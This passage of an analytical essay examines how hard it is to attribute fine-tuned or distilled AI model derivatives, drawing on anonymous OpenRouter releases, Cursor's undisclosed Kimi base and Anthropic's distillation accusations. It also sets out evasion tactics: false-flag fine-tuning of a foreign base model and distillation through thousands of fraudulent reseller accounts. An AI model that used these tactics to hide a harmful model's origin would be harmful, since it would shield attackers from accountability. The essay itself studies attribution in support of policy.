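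Training a model from scratch also takes less computation over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4,000 times as much as the fine-tune in the example. Twelve halvings would close that gap. At eight months each, someone could train an equivalent of R1 from scratch on one server eight years after its release. The interval gives a range of 5 to 14 years.

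Even eight years may be too soon. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help most at large scale, and that progress for small models had been considerably slower. On the other hand, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better hardware also lets the same computation fit into smaller facilities and eventually onto consumer graphics cards.

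For attribution, open weights matter much more than the falling cost of training from scratch. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, so nobody had to wait eight years to work with a model of that quality. As training takes less computation, the number of suspects grows gradually, and a government could watch the trend and adjust its limits. An open-weight release adds thousands of suspects in a day, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Investigators would then need several independent pieces of evidence to be confident about any one suspect, as in the earlier example with 10,000 possible culprits.

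### Compared with malware

A derivative resembles malware in most of the ways that make malware hard to attribute.

| | Malware | Small derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nothing for a copy; up to years of skilled work for a new tool | Nothing for a copy; about $1,400 in the example, plus data and skill |
| Copying | Free | Free |
| Anonymous release | Easy | Easy |
| Traces left | Reused code, control servers, accounts | Features of the base model; rental and upload records |
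| Reuse by others | Common | Common, and others can train it further |
| Does the harm reveal the author? | Sometimes, through the choice of target | Seldom, if author and user are different people |

Malware usually runs on the victim's computer, but an attacker who uses a large language model has to keep it running throughout the attack on chips that they own, rent or have hijacked. This leaves evidence that can help investigators trace the model's user, but not its developer. A small model leaves less of this evidence because it can run on a single graphics card.

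Fine-tunes also differ in how many people may stand between the author and the harm. One person might fine-tune a model, a second might merge it with another and upload it again, and a third might use it for fraud years later. The choice of victim would be a clue only about the third person. Criminal gangs that rent out ransomware create a similar problem, but they usually keep in touch with the users because they want a share of the ransom. Someone who gives a model away has no such tie to its users.

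The most important difference is that the technical evidence identifies the base model rather than whoever fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's structure unchanged and moves most of its weights only slightly, so an investigator who has the weights of both the derivative and the base can usually identify the base with great confidence by comparing them. But the base model's developer may have had no part in the fine-tuning. The comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two people who had a copy of the base, so it doesn't help determine which of them fine-tuned it.

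Shared malware also misleads investigators in this way, but its first users are attackers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model is usually a company that released it for ordinary commercial reasons. A government could still hold the company responsible for publishing a model that others could easily make dangerous, but that would not identify who made the derivative.

A state could exploit this confusion by fine-tuning a Chinese model to make its attack look Chinese, which costs no more than fine-tuning an American one. Groups in many countries use Chinese models, so investigators experienced with false flags would treat the base model as weak evidence of who was responsible, though politicians and journalists might be less careful.

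Investigators often won't have the model's weights. The victim of an attack may see only what the model wrote or did, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Anonymous models on OpenRouter

Developers had a chance to practice this kind of attribution in 2026, when several companies released models anonymously on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. On March 11, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared there without a developer's name, and many people guessed that it was DeepSeek's next model, V4.

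NDTV's *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing* reports evidence on whether the model Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's V4. When reporters questioned Hunter Alpha, it gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Its listing advertised a trillion parameters and a million-token context window, much like the specifications that Chinese media expected for V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the model's style of reasoning was probably the best clue, because such a style is hard to disguise. But Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, because its handling of tokens and signs of its architecture differed from DeepSeek's existing models.

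Ozkul was right. On March 18 the electronics company Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. The head of Xiaomi's AI team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek and helped build R1. That might explain some of the resemblance, since researchers keep their habits when they change employers.

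Most of the clues were weak because they fitted other Chinese developers nearly as well as DeepSeek. Ozkul's comparison was better evidence, but it could only rule out developers whose earlier models he had, and it did not point to Xiaomi. Five months after the correction, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still wrongly described Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek's V4.

Developers had more success tracing Ox Alpha, which appeared on August 20. International Business Times Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* describes an analysis in which Ox Alpha split text into tokens the same way as the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM models in all 30 tests. It also returned error code 1214, which the analysts associated with GLM. *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, recounts another test in which somebody deliberately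 sent a faulty request and the error message exposed server details that suggested a link to Z.ai.

Some developers did not accept this evidence. They thought Ox Alpha used one of OpenAI's tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens, and some began to suspect Microsoft. Z.ai settled the matter on August 26 by claiming the model. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reports that it was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights Z.ai then published.

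The correct guess was possible because Z.ai had released similar models before, much as the FBI could connect the Sony attack to earlier North Korean malware. A first-time developer would have given analysts no earlier models for comparison. Publishing the weights also made the clues less useful. Until August 26, a model that behaved exactly like Ox Alpha almost certainly came from Z.ai, but since then it could come from anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3-Flash.

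Xiaomi claimed its anonymous model after seven days, and Z.ai claimed its own after six. Z.ai had claimed an earlier one, Pony Alpha, after five. These delays are short by the standards of cyber attribution, but in each case the developer identified itself and had good reasons to. A company that tests a model anonymously gets opinions that its reputation hasn't influenced, and the mystery brings publicity. The cases are therefore little guide to how long a developer could stay hidden if it wanted to.

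These cases also differ from an anonymous upload of weights. Xiaomi and Z.ai ran their models on servers, and OpenRouter presumably knew where it was sending its users' requests. A government with legal power over OpenRouter could have demanded that information. An anonymous uploader has no server that can return a revealing error message, and the hosting site may know only an email address and an IP address. But investigators can examine the weights directly, which would usually help them identify the base model.

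### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

Cursor publicly released Composer 2, but its announcement didn't mention that the model was built on a Kimi model. A developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer that let him read it. He found a label for the model in an outgoing request. According to VentureBeat, the label contained "anysphere", the name of Cursor's parent company, and "kimi-k2p5-rl", which identified the base model and suggested reinforcement learning.

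Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and Aman Sanger, one of its founders, said it had been a mistake not to mention Kimi. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company, so Cursor had failed to disclose the model but had not stolen it.

Fynn could identify the base only because of a careless label. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again. A more patient analyst might have suspected Kimi without the label, because the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active at a time, and Kimi K2.5 has nearly the same dimensions. But developers can copy an architecture without copying the weights, so matching dimensions are weaker evidence than a label.

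An American company did about three quarters of Composer 2's training, if Robinson's estimate is right. But if the model had appeared anonymously and investigators had found only the second half of the label, they would have correctly traced the base to a Chinese company and might well have concluded that the model was Chinese.

### Anthropic's distillation accusations

A developer can also make a derivative without the original's weights by training a model on the original's outputs, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but a competitor can do the same by collecting answers as a customer.

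In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models, which the company does not sell in China. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers allegedly bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with those of unrelated customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

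Anthropic says that it attributed each campaign with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It gives somewhat different reasons for each developer:

- **DeepSeek.** Accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot.** The data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
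- **MiniMax.** Request data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The matches to named staff are the most persuasive evidence, because a coincidence is unlikely and a forger would have needed to know in advance that Anthropic would check. The timing of MiniMax's campaign is weaker evidence by itself, since many developers would switch to a better model as soon as it came out. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the post describes types of evidence but contains no account records, internet addresses or payment details. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the accusations to argue for export controls that would hold them back. Its claims may well be correct, but readers have to take them on trust,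 much as they did Britain's statement on NotPetya.

The evidence comes almost entirely from customer records, and chip or power records would have been of little use. If each of the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax produced 2,000 tokens of training data, training a model with 10 billion active parameters once on all of it would take about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The eight H100s in the example could do that in less than six days. A large AI company could fit that into its ordinary work without anyone outside noticing.

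Distillation from a closed model is easier to attribute than an ordinary fine-tune, because the developer has to keep contacting the company whose model it is copying. A developer who distills an open-weight model can run it privately without contacting anyone. Customer records show only who sent the requests. Anthropic inferred from the volume and pattern of the requests that the answers were for training. That inference is plausible for 13 million exchanges but would be harder to be sure of for a few thousand.

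### How much a small derivative can do

Defenders of the original claim can reply that a hidden derivative is seldom worth worrying about, because its base model limits what it can do. A fine-tune of 10²¹ FLOP adds very little to what a model learned from at least a thousand times as much computation. If the most dangerous capabilities first appear in frontier models whose developers keep the weights private, a person with one server has to wait for an open model to catch up, and governments and companies could use that time to prepare.

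The reply is partly right, but recent open-weight models weaken it. The clearest case is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which uses the same 743-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. All of its gains came from further training of that base. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

GLM-5.3's gains in cybersecurity surprised Z.ai. The company had added training data on finding software vulnerabilities and expected a modest improvement, but as it scaled up the training, the model began to form coherent plans for multi-step attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test built from real software vulnerabilities, ahead of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of GLM-5.2 would therefore have poorly predicted what somebody could achieve by training its base model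 further.

This case is good evidence that further training on an existing base model can add dangerous skills, but not that an amateur could have done it. Z.ai is one of China's leading AI companies. GLM-5.3, with 743 billion parameters, is too big to train on eight H100s, and its further training presumably took much more than 10²¹ FLOP. The model also still trailed Mythos 5 on two other cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so its lead on CyberGym may partly reflect how closely the new training data resembled that test.

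Small models have improved too. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 is an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. VentureBeat reports that it performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and two international programming contests. It is the same size as the earlier example of what one server can train, so a person with eight H100s can now start from a model that solves problems very few people can. But contest problems are well defined and their answers are easy to check, so skill at them is only indirect evidence that a model could help with a real attack.

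Claims about specialized derivatives also need some caution. Harvey says that Tenet completes nearly twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Harvey's own legal benchmark, but improves on Kimi K3 by only 20% on a related test of contract work. An independent audit found that most of Tenet's headline results were self-reported or came from Harvey's own benchmarks. An anonymous author's boasts about a dangerous derivative would deserve at least as much skepticism.

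How well the reply holds up depends on the danger. MAIM mainly concerns a state that tries to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. That would probably require many copies of a capable model and a great deal of computation for their experiments, so a fine-tune on one server does little to weaken the proposal. Fraud, intrusions and help with weapons are different, because a single person might do serious damage with a model well behind the frontier. For those harms, whoever made a derivative could be about as hard to identify as a malware author.

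Developers of open-weight models have the most control just before they publish the weights. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after the model's launch, if a safety evaluation went well. Until then, customers of Z.ai's online service could train other models on GLM-5.3's answers, but only Z.ai, or someone who had stolen the weights, could fine-tune GLM-5.3 itself. After publication, anyone with the necessary chips could fine-tune it, and Z.ai's evaluation would not cover the resulting versions.
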